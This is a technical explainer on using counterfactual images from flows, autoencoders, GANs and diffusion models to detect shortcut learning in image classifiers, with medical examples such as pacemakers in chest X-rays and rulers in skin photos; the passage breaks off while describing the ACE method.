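# On-manifold counterfactual explanations for detecting shortcut learning in image classifiers

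## Shortcuts, counterfactual images and the data manifold

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, such as diseased or healthy heart, or malignant or benign mole. Engineers train it by feeding it labelled images and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. It can learn to use any feature that predicts the labels, including one that has nothing to do with hearts or moles.

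Counterfactual images can show which features a trained classifier relies on. An auditor alters a real image with a generator (a model trained to produce realistic images) and records any change in the classifier's output. The altered image must stay realistic, and this requirement causes much of the method's difficulty.

### Shortcuts and confounds

Doctors implant pacemakers in people with heart disease, so pacemakers and the diagnosis tend to appear together in collections of chest X-rays. The main example in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) is a heart disease classifier that can score well by detecting the pacemaker, without having learned much about hearts. Photographs of suspicious moles often include a ruler for scale, and Physics World's *deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes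 a network for malignant skin lesions that turned out to be detecting the ruler. Surgical ink can also mislead classifiers. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler and colleagues tested a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. According to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), ink markings raised the classifier's melanoma scores and caused it to flag more harmless moles.

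The cue can also be the machine that took the picture. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, trained a breast cancer classifier on mammograms from one US institution and from the UK's National Health Service. In their British screening test set, which contains far more cancers than ordinary screening would find, 64.4% of exams from one scanner model showed cancer, compared with 29.8% from an older model by the same maker. The classifier tended to give higher cancer scores to exams from the newer scanner.

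A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data and that the classifier uses, even though it is not what the task is about. A *confound* is a feature that correlates with the label in the data, whether or not any classifier uses it. Every shortcut is a confound, but many confounds never become shortcuts, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

Cancer pathology shows how easily a classifier could learn a shortcut. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined 20 encoders, networks that turn a patch of tissue into a list of numbers that other classifiers use as input. A simple probe given only those numbers identified the hospital that had prepared the slide, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 0.91 to 1.00. If one hospital sends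 mostly malignant tissue and another mostly benign, a classifier built on such an encoder could diagnose cancer from the staining and the scanner. However, as the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out, the presence of scanner or hospital information in a network does not by itself demonstrate reliance on it. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) provides stronger evidence by tracing wrong cancer-type predictions to images of other classes from the same medical centre, as one would expect if the predictions relied partly on the centre.

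### Why the usual test does not catch it

Engineers normally hold back a random part of their data and measure accuracy on it. A random split gives both parts the same correlations, so a rule that relies on the pacemaker works as well on the held-back X-rays as on the training ones.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were always in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved around. It had learned position, and no test with the original arrangement could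 have shown whether it had learned position or shape.

Pooling data from several sources can make the problem worse, because the shortcut then inflates the measured performance. Tsue and colleagues measured their mammography classifier by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cancer exam gets a higher score than a randomly chosen cancer-free one. The AUC was 0.838 on the US exams, 0.892 on the UK exams, and 0.945 on the two together. Cancer was present in 0.9% of the US test exams and 31.4% of the UK ones, so about three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test set compare a UK cancer exam with a US cancer-free one. A classifier that simply scores UK exams higher ranks those pairs correctly, which raises the pooled AUC. When the researchers drew cancers and non-cancers equally from both countries during training, the pooled AUC fell to 0.920 while both separate AUCs rose.

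The obvious remedy is to draw training and test images from different sources, which can reveal when a model's accuracy depends on the source. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to predict 58 clinical and genetic features from tumour slides, once with hospitals mixed at random between training and test data and once with each hospital confined to one side. Separating the hospitals lowered AUC by 0.069 on average, and 20 of the 56 features that had seemed predictable no longer were. But such a drop doesn't show which cue the networks relied on, because hospitals differ in their patients as well as their staining and scanners. Weng and colleagues raise the same objection to comparing accuracy on images with and without a pacemaker, since other differences between the two groups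 of people could cause the gap.

A cleaner experiment keeps the patient the same and changes only the cue. Ordinary image editing is enough when the cue is simple. Physician's Weekly describes a study that ran a commercial classifier on images of 130 moles and melanomas with and without digitally added scale bars. It is harder to remove a pacemaker from an X-ray and fill in the anatomy behind it, and even harder to change a whole mammogram to look as if a different scanner had recorded it. The generator is used to make these more difficult edits.

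### The counterfactual objective

The idea of explaining a decision by the smallest change that would reverse it has a standard mathematical form. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, trace it to work by Wachter and colleagues in 2017. Let x be the original image, f the audited classifier and t the class one wants to reach. The counterfactual x′ is the image that minimises

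λ · loss(f(x′), t) + d(x, x′)

The loss is small when the classifier gives class t a high probability (Wachter's version uses the squared difference between the output and the desired one). The second term, d, is the distance between the altered image and the original. The weight λ balances the two terms, and in the original formulation it increases until the class changes. Both terms are needed, because any picture of class t would satisfy the loss alone, while x itself minimizes the distance.

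The formula does not require the altered image to be realistic. The natural way to solve it for an image is to treat each pixel as a variable, compute the gradient (the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the score for class t fastest), take a small step that way, and repeat until the classifier reaches a set confidence. The result is nearly always useless as an explanation. In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) did this with a photograph of a face that their classifier had labelled "not blond". The classifier labelled the altered photograph "blond" with high confidence, but the hair looked the same, and the difference between the two pictures looked like unstructured noise.

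Such an image is an *adversarial example*, in which a change that has no meaning to a human viewer flips the predicted class. It satisfies the objective better than a face with blond hair does, because it lies much closer to the original when distance is measured by pixel differences. A 64 × 64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, and tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the output. An adversarial example doesn't help identify shortcuts, because the change doesn't correspond to a pacemaker, a ruler or anything else one could name.

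### The manifold hypothesis

The usual explanation is that the search has left the region where training constrained the classifier's behaviour. Almost every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static. The *manifold hypothesis* is the assumption that realistic images occupy a thin, curved region of pixel space, the *data manifold*, with far fewer independent directions than there are pixels, much as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. The classifier is trained only on points on the manifold, so its output just off the manifold can be almost anything. Dombrowski and colleagues argue that the pixel gradient will, with high probability, point straight off the manifold.

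The proposed solution is to search only along the data manifold. Dombrowski and colleagues define a counterfactual as the nearest realistic image, measured along the manifold, that the classifier assigns to class t with confidence above a chosen threshold. This changes which images count as close. Rotating a handwritten digit by a few degrees, for example, changes many pixels but moves the image only a short distance along the manifold.

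They checked the idea where the true manifold is known exactly, on a helix in three-dimensional space with its upper half as one class and its lower half as the other. Over 1,000 successful searches in the ordinary coordinates, the end points lay a median distance of 2.34 from the helix. Searches through a generator trained on the helix ended at a median distance of 0.01. (They also prove, under assumptions about how well the generator fits the data, that the search stays on the manifold.)

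The manifold of photographs or X-rays has no known equation, so a generator has to stand in for it. In practice, "on-manifold" therefore means "within what this generator can produce". Verma and colleagues consider a counterfactual realistic partly if it respects the correlations observed among features. This is sensible when a bank tells an applicant how to qualify for a loan, but it can make shortcuts harder to detect, because a shortcut is itself an observed correlation. A generator that has learned that pacemakers go with enlarged hearts may change both at once, a tendency known as *entanglement*, and the image then no longer isolates the effect of either on the classifier.

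### Two questions, and a third that sounds the same

A *class counterfactual* shows an auditor what would flip a classifier's decision about an image. It is a realistic version of the image, changed as little as possible, that the classifier assigns to another class. The audited classifier guides the search, and the auditor need not suspect a particular shortcut beforehand, but a person must then look at the result and identify what changed. A smaller heart would be a medically relevant change, but if the heart stays the same and the pacemaker fades, the auditor has reason to suspect that the classifier uses the pacemaker as a shortcut.

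An auditor who already suspects a particular shortcut can test it with a *shortcut counterfactual*, a version of the image in which that shortcut is added or removed and the rest is meant to stay the same. Weng and colleagues guide the search for this version with a separate classifier, trained to recognise pacemakers, and use the audited classifier only afterwards, to compare its output on the two versions. A large shift in output when the true diagnosis has not changed is evidence that the classifier relies on the shortcut, and the shift can be averaged over a whole test set. The method requires someone to suspect the pacemaker first and label enough images with and without one.

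Class counterfactuals and shortcut counterfactuals both differ from the counterfactuals of a structural causal model, which is a set of equations stating how each variable (age, disease, treatment, the image) depends on its causes and on background circumstances particular to the individual. To compute a causal counterfactual, one holds the background fixed, changes one variable and works out the effects on everything downstream. If that variable is heart disease, the pacemaker should disappear from the image along with the disease, because a patient who had never been ill would not have received one. In a class counterfactual, the same disappearance would be grounds for suspecting a shortcut. If the variable is the pacemaker, the heart might change shape too, because it would have gone without treatment, whereas a shortcut counterfactual deliberately leaves the heart unchanged, even if no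 real medical history would produce that image.

Weng and colleagues cite work that builds causal counterfactuals, combining an autoencoder with a structural causal model to alter demographic attributes in brain scans and chest X-rays. An auditor's question is narrower because it concerns the classifier, not the patient. The auditor can answer it by running the classifier on an edited image, without a theory of heart disease, but needs evidence that the edit changed only the intended feature.

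### What a counterfactual adds to a heatmap

Heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by how much it contributed to the output, are a more familiar tool than counterfactual images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the two as alternative ways of explaining a single decision. Heatmaps have worked fairly well when the shortcut occupies its own region of the image. For example, one well-known classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, which is easy to spot as a bright patch on a heatmap.

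Heatmaps cannot show a property that has no specific location in the image. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a classifier has to separate circles from squares in a data set where all the circles are twice as large as the squares. The classifier may well use size and ignore shape. A heatmap can only highlight features already present in the image, so it highlights the figure whether the classifier uses size or shape. If the classifier uses size, a counterfactual shows a larger square that is now classified as a circle, or a smaller circle that is classified as a square, which makes the reliance on size easy to see.

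A missing object is just as hard to highlight. In the US mammograms of Tsue and colleagues, images without a burned-in view marker (a label giving the side and angle of the picture) showed cancer about twice as often as images with one. A network given only the markers, with all breast tissue removed, reached an AUC of 0.691 on those exams. In an image without a marker, a heatmap can only highlight the empty corner where the marker would be. Adding a marker and measuring the change in the network's score directly tests whether the network relies on the marker's absence.

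The circles-and-squares example also relies on an unstated assumption that the generator can recombine features it never saw combined. The data set contains no large squares, so a generator that had learned the data perfectly could not draw one. The search would then have to turn the small square into a large circle, which changes shape and size together and so doesn't show which of them the classifier relies on. Class counterfactuals are also not always easier to read than heatmaps. In the pacemaker case that Weng and colleagues illustrate, both mark regions that include the pacemaker, but neither clearly singles it out, so an expert still has to inspect the pictures.

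### The generators

The generators in use all have a *latent space*, a set of internal coordinates from which the model produces an image. A small change to these coordinates tends to alter something visible, such as the width of a heart, whereas a small change to the pixels only adds noise.

A *normalizing flow* is an invertible network that pairs each image with exactly one latent code, and vice versa. Encoding therefore loses no information, but each layer has to be as large as the image, so memory becomes a problem at high resolution. An *autoencoder* has an encoder, which usually compresses the image into a shorter code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that code, except for any details lost in encoding.

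In a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a generator trains against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. GANs can produce sharp, high-resolution images, but they have no built-in way to find the latent code for a given X-ray, so the auditor has to search for a code that generates a close match.

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from images. During training, random noise is gradually added to real images until they are obscured, and a network learns to estimate that noise. The model can then generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. To alter an existing image, the auditor partly obscures it with noise, then steers the denoising towards the wanted class or cue.

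## Searching the latent space of a flow, autoencoder or GAN

Flows, autoencoders and GANs all turn a latent code z into an image g(z), so an auditor can run the same search with any of them. The search leaves the generator g and the audited classifier f unchanged and adjusts only the code. Dombrowski and colleagues give the simplest version and call its results diffeomorphic counterfactuals. (A diffeomorphism is a smooth, reversible change of coordinates. A normalizing flow provides one exactly, while the other generators only approximate it.)

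### The algorithm

The search needs an image x, a target class t, a confidence threshold Λ, a step size η and a maximum number of steps N. With f_t as the probability that the classifier gives to class t, it runs as follows:

1. Encode the image as z = g⁻¹(x), or find the closest available code if the generator has no exact inverse.
2. Compute the gradient of f_t(g(z)) with respect to z, which is the direction in latent space that raises the target probability fastest.
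3. Move z a small step of size η in that direction.
4. Decode the new code and run the classifier on the image. If f_t(g(z)) is above Λ, return g(z) as the counterfactual. Otherwise go back to step 2, and give up after N rounds.

Computing the gradient requires access to the classifier's weights, but neither network needs retraining. One generator of chest X-rays can therefore be used to audit any number of chest X-ray classifiers. Some GAN methods instead train the generator together with the classifier they explain, so each new classifier needs a new generator.

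The algorithm has no distance term, unlike Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual objective. The result stays close to the original only because the search starts there and stops once the confidence passes Λ, so the search may miss the nearest counterfactual. Dombrowski and colleagues mostly set Λ to 0.99, which makes the change easier to see but moves the image well past the point where the class flips. REVISE, a latent-space method that Shalmali Joshi and colleagues published in 2019, keeps a distance term. In a comparison on photographs of faces, the term kept counterfactuals closer to the originals, but the search took longer and an independently trained classifier agreed less often with the new label.

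The changes are usually easy to describe. When the search turned a handwritten four into a nine, the gap at the top closed into a loop while the slant and stroke width stayed the same. With "enlarged heart" as the target class, it mostly brightened the centre of healthy chest X-rays, making the heart look bigger. The method also works on networks that output a number. Dombrowski and colleagues applied it to one that counts pedestrians in a shopping mall, and raising the count made people appear at the edges of the picture and around dark areas. Separate tests are needed to establish whether such images faithfully explain the classifier.

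### Why a latent step stays near the data

This search differs from the pixel search that produces adversarial examples only in the choice of coordinates. A short calculation shows why that choice matters.

Let J be the *Jacobian* of the generator, a table with one row for each pixel value and one column for each latent coordinate. Each entry gives the rate at which that pixel value changes as that coordinate moves. By the chain rule, the gradient in latent space is the pixel gradient multiplied by the transpose of J:

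∇_z f_t(g(z)) = Jᵀ ∇_x f_t(x)

The search moves z by η times this amount. For a small step, the decoded image moves by J times the change in z, so

g(z_new) ≈ x + η J Jᵀ ∇_x f_t(x)

with an error that shrinks as the square of η. A pixel search would instead move to x + η ∇_x f_t(x). To first order, then, a latent step is the pixel step multiplied by the matrix J Jᵀ.

The singular value decomposition of J splits the generator's local behaviour into perpendicular directions in image space. Each direction has a singular value σ, the distance the image moves in that direction when the latent code moves by one unit. The matrix J Jᵀ filters the pixel gradient by multiplying its component along each direction by σ².

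Suppose that changing the width of the heart has σ = 1, that some pattern of static has σ = 0.01, and that the pixel gradient is 100 times stronger along the static. The filter multiplies each component by σ², which leaves the heart component unchanged and multiplies the static by 0.0001, so the change to the heart becomes 100 times larger than the change to the static. The filter suppresses a genuine cue just as strongly if the generator varies it only faintly, however much the classifier relies on it.

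Dombrowski and colleagues checked this on their three-dimensional helix. At each point they drew the box spanned by the three directions of J Jᵀ, scaled by their factors. The boxes were almost line segments, pointing along the curve. This explains why their latent searches ended much closer to the helix than searches in the ordinary coordinates. For flows trained on images, they averaged the factors over 100 images per data set and found a few large values and many small ones, as expected if images lie near a low-dimensional surface.

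### The two theorems

The filter keeps the search near the data only if the directions leading away from the data are the ones with small factors. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that this condition holds in an idealised limit.

They assume that the data fill a thin layer of thickness δ around an N_D-dimensional manifold D in an N_X-dimensional pixel space. Each point of D has N_X − N_D directions perpendicular to D. The symbol γ⁻¹ denotes the matrix J Jᵀ, and γ⁻¹_⊥i is the factor by which this matrix scales vectors along the i-th perpendicular direction.

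Theorem 1 covers normalizing flows. Let p be the distribution of the real data and q the distribution of the images that the flow generates. The assumption that the flow is well trained takes the form KL(p, q) < ε, for some ε between 0 and 1, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two distributions agree. Then

γ⁻¹_⊥i → 0 as δ → 0, for every perpendicular direction i.

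The proof starts from the fact that such a flow must place more than 1 − ε of its probability inside the layer. As the layer gets thinner, the flow must map the same share of its latent space into a smaller region. A latent step that points across the layer therefore moves the image a shorter and shorter distance, and the factor goes to zero.

Theorem 2 covers autoencoders and GANs, which usually have far fewer latent coordinates than pixels. They cannot move the image at all along many perpendicular directions, so the factor there is exactly zero. The theorem deals with the remaining perpendicular directions. It assumes that the generator covers all the data, D ⊂ g(Z), where Z is the latent space, and that the images it can produce extend beyond D in each of those directions. Again γ⁻¹_⊥i → 0 as δ → 0. The proof follows a latent path of fixed length that the generator maps across the layer.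 The mapped path can be no longer than the layer is thick, so the movement per unit of latent distance goes to zero with δ.

Real images form a layer of nonzero thickness, and nobody can compute the KL divergence for a collection of X-rays, because p is unknown. The theorems therefore explain why the method tends to work, but they do not certify any particular counterfactual. The most demanding assumption for an audit is that the generator covers all the data. A GAN that never learned to generate pacemakers violates this assumption, and searching its latent space cannot add a pacemaker to an image, even if the audited classifier depends entirely on pacemakers.

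### What each generator loses

A normalizing flow encodes images without loss, so any difference between the original and the counterfactual comes from the search. Flows use a lot of memory, which limits image size, and Dombrowski and colleagues ran their face experiments with flows on small images.

An autoencoder avoids losing detail only if it is perfectly trained and its latent space has exactly as many dimensions as the data manifold, which is unknown for real images. On handwritten digits, the autoencoder's counterfactuals were blurrier than a GAN's, although the GAN added some stray pixels.

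A GAN can work at much higher resolution. Dombrowski and colleagues used StyleGAN, a widely used GAN, to produce counterfactual faces of 1024 × 1024 pixels, which they shrank to 64 × 64 before passing them to the classifier. The difficulty is the first step of the algorithm, finding a code for the image. For a GAN this step is called *GAN inversion*, and it typically means solving a second optimisation problem:

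z = argmin over ẑ of ‖h(g(ẑ)) − h(x)‖

Here h stands for the activations in a middle layer of another network, so the procedure looks for a code whose image resembles x in that network's features. The search can get stuck at a poor match because the problem has many local minima. Even a perfect match does not guarantee the right image, because two different images can produce nearly the same activations.

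When Dombrowski and colleagues inverted photographs of faces, the GAN failed to reproduce a raised arm in one picture and altered a detailed background in another. The backgrounds changed even more during the search that followed. Inversion could also remove a pacemaker from an X-ray before the search begins, and an auditor who compared the counterfactual with the original X-ray would then mistake the missing pacemaker for an effect of the classifier.

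Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this mistake in their difference images for autoencoders and GANs by comparing the counterfactual with the reconstruction g(z). It also makes sense to run the classifier on the reconstruction before searching. If its output differs from its output on the original image, the generator has lost something that the classifier uses.

### Gaps in the data

The algorithm measures its steps by straight-line distance in latent space, although the space is generally neither flat nor evenly filled with data. Steps of the same length may barely alter the image in one region and transform it in another, and some regions may have no training data nearby, so the generator has to extrapolate there.

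Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the problem in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, using a wavy sheet in three-dimensional space with a hole cut in the middle. They trained a normalizing flow on points from the sheet and searched its latent space for counterfactuals. Some of the paths went straight through the hole. The flow had learned the hole poorly, which is unsurprising because flows usually start from a Gaussian distribution of latent codes. That distribution has no gap in it, and a smooth, reversible map can stretch it but cannot tear a hole in it.

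This is consistent with Theorem 1, which concerns directions perpendicular to the sheet. The hole lies within the sheet's surface, so a step into it looks locally like any other step along the data. In an audit, the hole might be a combination of features that no patient has. A path that crosses it passes through unrealistic images. If the classifier reaches the target confidence on one of them, the search stops and returns it.

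### Riemannian traversal

As a remedy, Pegios and colleagues propose changing how the search measures distance. A *Riemannian metric* is a rule that gives the length of a small step at each point of a space, so the same step can have different lengths at different points. In latent space, the natural choice is to measure a step by how far it moves the decoded image, which the matrix JᵀJ encodes. Mathematicians call this a pull-back metric because it carries distances in image space back to the latent space.

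They use a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose decoder produces both an average output μ(z) and an uncertainty σ(z) for each code (this σ is unrelated to the singular values above). The metric then has two parts:

M(z) = J_μᵀ J_μ + J_σᵀ J_σ

The first part measures how fast the output changes, and the second measures how fast the uncertainty changes. Pegios and colleagues design σ(z) to be small near the codes of training examples and to grow away from them. This penalizes entering a gap in the data but doesn't prevent it.

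The search computes the gradient of the classification loss, multiplies it by the inverse of M(z), scales the result to unit length and takes a step of size η in the opposite direction. Since M(z) is large at the edge of a gap, its inverse shrinks the part of the step that leads into the gap. A variant, RSGD-C, measures distance in image space by how much the audited classifier's last hidden layer changes instead of by raw values. On the wavy sheet, both versions avoided crossing the hole, while ordinary latent search in the same VAE strayed from the data.

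Without the uncertainty term, the decoded step would be the pixel gradient multiplied by J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ, the matrix that projects onto the directions the decoder can reach. That matrix weights all reachable directions equally, whereas J Jᵀ suppresses the ones with small singular values. In a normalizing flow every direction is reachable, so the projection would change nothing and the search would follow the pixel gradient again.

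The tests on real data used tables of personal and financial records, not images. For 7,859 people from a census data set, the researchers looked for changes that would make a classifier predict an income above $50,000. After 100 steps without a distance penalty, the counterfactuals from ordinary latent search were an average of 0.33 from the nearest real record, compared with 0.06 for the Riemannian search. The ordinary search succeeded 99% of the time and the Riemannian search 96%. After 50 steps, the ordinary search had also succeeded 99% of the time, but the Riemannian search only 70%.

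Part of the gap in distance arises because ordinary search moves faster and goes further past the decision boundary. But even at equal confidence, the Riemannian counterfactuals stayed closer to the data. On a second data set, about credit risk, the benefit was much smaller, with the average distance falling from 0.026 to 0.021. The success rate also fell, from 100% to 92%.

Images are harder to handle. Pegios and colleagues note that existing methods for getting reliable uncertainties from a VAE work only in low-dimensional spaces, and that the Jacobians require a lot of computation for complex networks.

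### Perceptual geodesics

Staying on the manifold does not rule out adversarial examples. A powerful generator can produce a realistic cat that the classifier labels a dog because of a subtle change in the fur that means nothing to a person. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) argue that both ordinary and Riemannian latent searches are prone to such failures on detailed images. They attribute this partly to how distance is measured, since pixel differences correspond poorly to what people notice and the features of an ordinary classifier are themselves easy to fool.

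The method measures distance with a *robust* network, which was trained partly on images altered to mislead it. Earlier research found that the features of such networks respond less to meaningless perturbations and better match human judgements of similarity. Let h_k(x) be the activations in layer k of the robust network. The distance between two similar images is a weighted sum, over several layers, of the squared differences in h_k, where each weight is inversely proportional to the layer's size. The robust network is separate from the audited classifier, and its weights stay fixed.

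Instead of moving a single code step by step, the method adjusts a whole path of codes z₀, z₁, …, z_T, which starts at the original image and ends in the target class. It minimises the energy of the path:

E = ½ Σᵢ Σₖ (w_k / δt) ‖h_k(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − h_k(g(zᵢ))‖²

where w_k is the weight of layer k and δt = 1/T. The energy is low when the image changes gradually and by no more than necessary. A path that minimises it approximates a *geodesic*, the equivalent on a curved surface of a straight line.

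The procedure has two phases. It begins with a real image of the target class, such as a photograph of a dog when the original shows a cat, and draws a straight line in latent space between the two codes. In the first phase, 200 optimisation steps adjust the points in between while both ends stay fixed. In the second phase the dog end can move too, and 300 further steps minimise

E + λ · loss(f(g(z_T)), t)

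The weight λ starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps. At the same intervals, the algorithm finds the point on the path nearest to the original image that the classifier already labels a dog, makes it the new end of the path, and adds new points between the two ends. The end therefore moves towards the original while keeping the target label.

Zaher and colleagues tested the method with StyleGAN generators on animals, human faces and plant leaves. The following results are for the animal photographs. "Robust distance" is the perceptual difference between the original and the counterfactual, measured with robust features. The semantic margin compares each counterfactual's average distance to the 16 nearest training images outside the target class with its average distance to the 16 nearest inside it. These distances are computed with another robust network, which was not used in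 the search. A positive margin means that the counterfactual is closer to real images of the target class than to those of other classes.

| Search method | Flip rate | Pixel distance | Robust distance | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent search with a pixel-distance term (REVISE) | 98% | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.48 |
| Plain latent search, as in Dombrowski and colleagues | 92% | 1.49 | 0.79 | −0.14 |
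| Riemannian search, pixel metric | 96% | 1.32 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Riemannian search, classifier metric | 94% | 1.45 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Perceptual geodesic | 95% | 1.14 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

All five methods flip the class in more than 90% of cases, so the flip rate is almost no help in judging whether the animal has changed. REVISE has the highest flip rate and the smallest pixel distance, so an auditor using only those two measures would choose it, but its explanations are the worst of the five. Its counterfactuals lie closest to the wrong class, as one would expect of adversarial examples.

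The comparison favours the new method in some respects. It scores the images with robust networks, and only the perceptual geodesic uses a robust network in its search. However, the scoring networks were different models from the one used in the search, and the geodesic also did best on a standard perceptual distance based on an ordinary network (0.24, against 0.59 for the next best). The Riemannian baselines are reimplementations for StyleGAN without the uncertainty term, so they do not test the full method of Pegios and colleagues. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because an ablation, which varies one component at a time, gives a semantic margin of 0.42 for the default configuration, not 0.74, though that is still far above the other methods. No people rated the images.

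A further experiment suggests that the audited classifier causes much of the lack of realism. When Zaher and colleagues replaced the standard animal classifier with a robust one, plain latent search produced far more realistic counterfactuals. Their robust version of the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when a set of generated images is more like a set of real ones, fell from 39.7 to 16.6. The perceptual geodesic scored 9.4 even when explaining a standard classifier.

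If a faint change in the fur flips the classifier, the classifier is sensitive to that change, and a metric that penalises faint changes makes the sensitivity harder for an auditor to find. The resulting image is easier to interpret, but it may not show the smallest change that would have flipped the output. This is a good tradeoff when the faint pattern is adversarial and has no meaning, but less clearly so when it could be the trace of a particular scanner.

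The starting image could also affect the result, since the path begins from a real member of the target class. Zaher and colleagues ran the search from 15 different starting images per original. When they turned cats into dogs, the counterfactuals differed from each other only about a fifth as much as random pairs of dog photographs. This shows that the choice of dog has little influence, but the test cannot rule out an effect from something all the starting images share, such as a pacemaker in every X-ray of a diseased heart.

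The method took 3.4 minutes per 512 × 512 image on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 1.6 minutes for plain latent search and 5.7 for the Riemannian version, which has to solve a system of equations at every step. A greater obstacle for medical audits is that the robust network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, which are very different from X-rays. Zaher and colleagues warn that their distance is most trustworthy when the generator and the robust network cover roughly the same kind of image.

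### Flat gradients near the decision boundary

All these searches also slow down or stall where the classifier's output hardly changes across latent space, because the gradient there is close to zero. *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026) reports that REVISE has this problem near decision boundaries. It describes a fix from CLARITY, a 2022 method that trains several classifiers directly on latent codes. These classifiers have smoother decision boundaries, which makes the gradient easier to follow.

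This fix requires extra training, and it complicates an audit because the new classifiers may rely on different features from the audited one. An image that changes their predictions is evidence about the audited classifier only if it also changes that classifier's prediction. Even then, the search may have changed features that the audited classifier ignores.

Lenkiewicz and colleagues compared REVISE and CLARITY with their own method, PLACE, on photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces. All three flipped the classifier's prediction for every image, so the plateau did not prevent REVISE from succeeding. But REVISE's images were much worse, with a perceptual distance from the originals of 0.952, compared with 0.244 for CLARITY and 0.21 for PLACE. CLARITY was the slowest, taking about 2.4 times as long as REVISE.

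PLACE searches the latent space of an autoencoder and uses a normalizing flow only to estimate how probable each code is among members of the target class. To keep counterfactuals plausible, it adds that probability to the objective, along with penalties for moving far from the original. But a probable code does not always decode to a realistic image. On faces, REVISE's codes had the highest average log-probability of the three methods, and its images were the least realistic.

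The probability term also does not depend on the audited classifier. It moves the image towards what is typical of the target class in the flow's training data. If most patients with heart disease in that data have pacemakers, the term favours adding one, whether or not pacemakers affect the classifier's output.

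## Guiding a diffusion or flow-matching model with the classifier

Because a diffusion model has no compact code to search, the auditor adds some noise to an image and steers the denoising towards the target class. The audited classifier has to provide the guidance, but it was trained on clean images, and most of the denoising runs on noisy ones. The main methods differ in how they deal with this mismatch.

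### Noising an image part of the way

If x₀ is the original image and ε is random noise drawn separately for every pixel, the noisy version at step t is

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where a_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. Counterfactual methods start the denoising from an intermediate step τ, not from the last. Weng and colleagues noise photographs of faces through 60 of 200 steps and medical images through 160 of 400.

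A moderate τ preserves the large structures of an image and erases the small ones. For example, setting a_τ = 0.5 scales both the image and the noise by 0.71. A single pixel that was 0.2 brighter than its surroundings is now 0.14 brighter, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.71 hides the difference. A patch of 20 × 20 pixels with the same extra brightness remains detectable, because averaging its 400 pixels divides the noise by 20, to about 0.035. The outline of the chest and the width of the heart therefore constrain the denoising, but the model has to redraw the fine detail.

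At each step, the diffusion model's network estimates the noise in x_t. That estimate gives a mean μ(x_t) and a variance Σ_t, from which the model draws the slightly cleaner image x_{t−1}. *Classifier guidance* shifts the mean:

μ_guided = μ(x_t) − Σ_t · ∇L

Here L is a loss that is small when the classifier gives the target class a high probability.

Running an ordinary classifier on x_t gives a ∇L that is as unreliable as it is elsewhere off the data manifold, because the classifier wasn't trained on noisy images. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, by Schrodi, Farid and colleagues, lists several ways around this. One is to train another classifier on noisy images. This works for generating images but is poorly suited to an audit, because the new classifier may not have the same shortcuts as the original. DiME, ACE and FastDiME keep the audited classifier and run it on a cleaner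 image.

### DiME, ACE and FastDiME

Guillaume Jeanneret and colleagues published DiME in 2022. At every step t, it does the following:

1. Run the diffusion model without guidance from x_t all the way to a clean image x̂_t.
2. Run the classifier on x̂_t and compute the gradient of L = λ_c · L_class + λ_1 · L_1 + λ_p · L_perc. The last two terms penalise distance from the original, L_1 in pixels and L_perc in the features of another network.
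3. Shift the mean by this gradient, draw x_{t−1} and discard x̂_t.

The inner run from step t takes about t denoising steps. With τ = 60, the inner runs take 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 steps in total, on top of the 60 that produce the counterfactual. The inner run is also random, so the same x_t can lead to different clean images and different gradients.

ACE, which Jeanneret and colleagues published in 2023, starts from an adversarial attack. Let F_τ(x′) be the image that results from noising x′ to step τ and denoising it again. As Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, write it, ACE adjusts the pixels of x′ to minimise

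L_class(F_τ(x′), t)

where t is now the target class. (ACE also adds a penalty on pixel differences.) Adversarial static mostly fails to survive the trip through F_τ, because the added noise drowns it and the denoiser does not restore it, so static does little to lower the loss. The denoiser thus filters the classifier's gradient much as the Jacobian of a flow or GAN does in a latent search.

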